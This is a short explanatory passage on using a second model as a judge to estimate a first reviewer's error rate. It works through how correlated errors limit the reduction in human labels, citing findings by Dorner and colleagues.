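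In the 1,000-report example, the team could estimate the first reviewer's accuracy by using the second reviewer as the judge, which in effect marks the first as right whenever the two agree. They agree on 846 of the 900 reports where the first reviewer is right and on 46 of the 100 where it is wrong. The correlation between these marks and the first reviewer's actual correctness is 0.46, so ρ² is 0.22. A team that would otherwise need 400 human labels would still need about 314. If the two reviewers' errors were independent given the experts' decision, ρ² would be 0.34 and the team would need about 265. Correlated errors make a second reviewer less useful for reducing the number of human labels needed, as well as for catching mistakes.

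In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theoretical limit allows. The limit applies to estimates of average performance, such as a reviewer's error rate, not to picking out the cases that a human should read. It also does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. A second reviewer that was wrong on only ten of the 1,000 reports, all of which the first reviewer got right, would cut the 400 labels to about 40. But if the team could afford to run such a model on every report, it would do better to use that model as the first reviewer.
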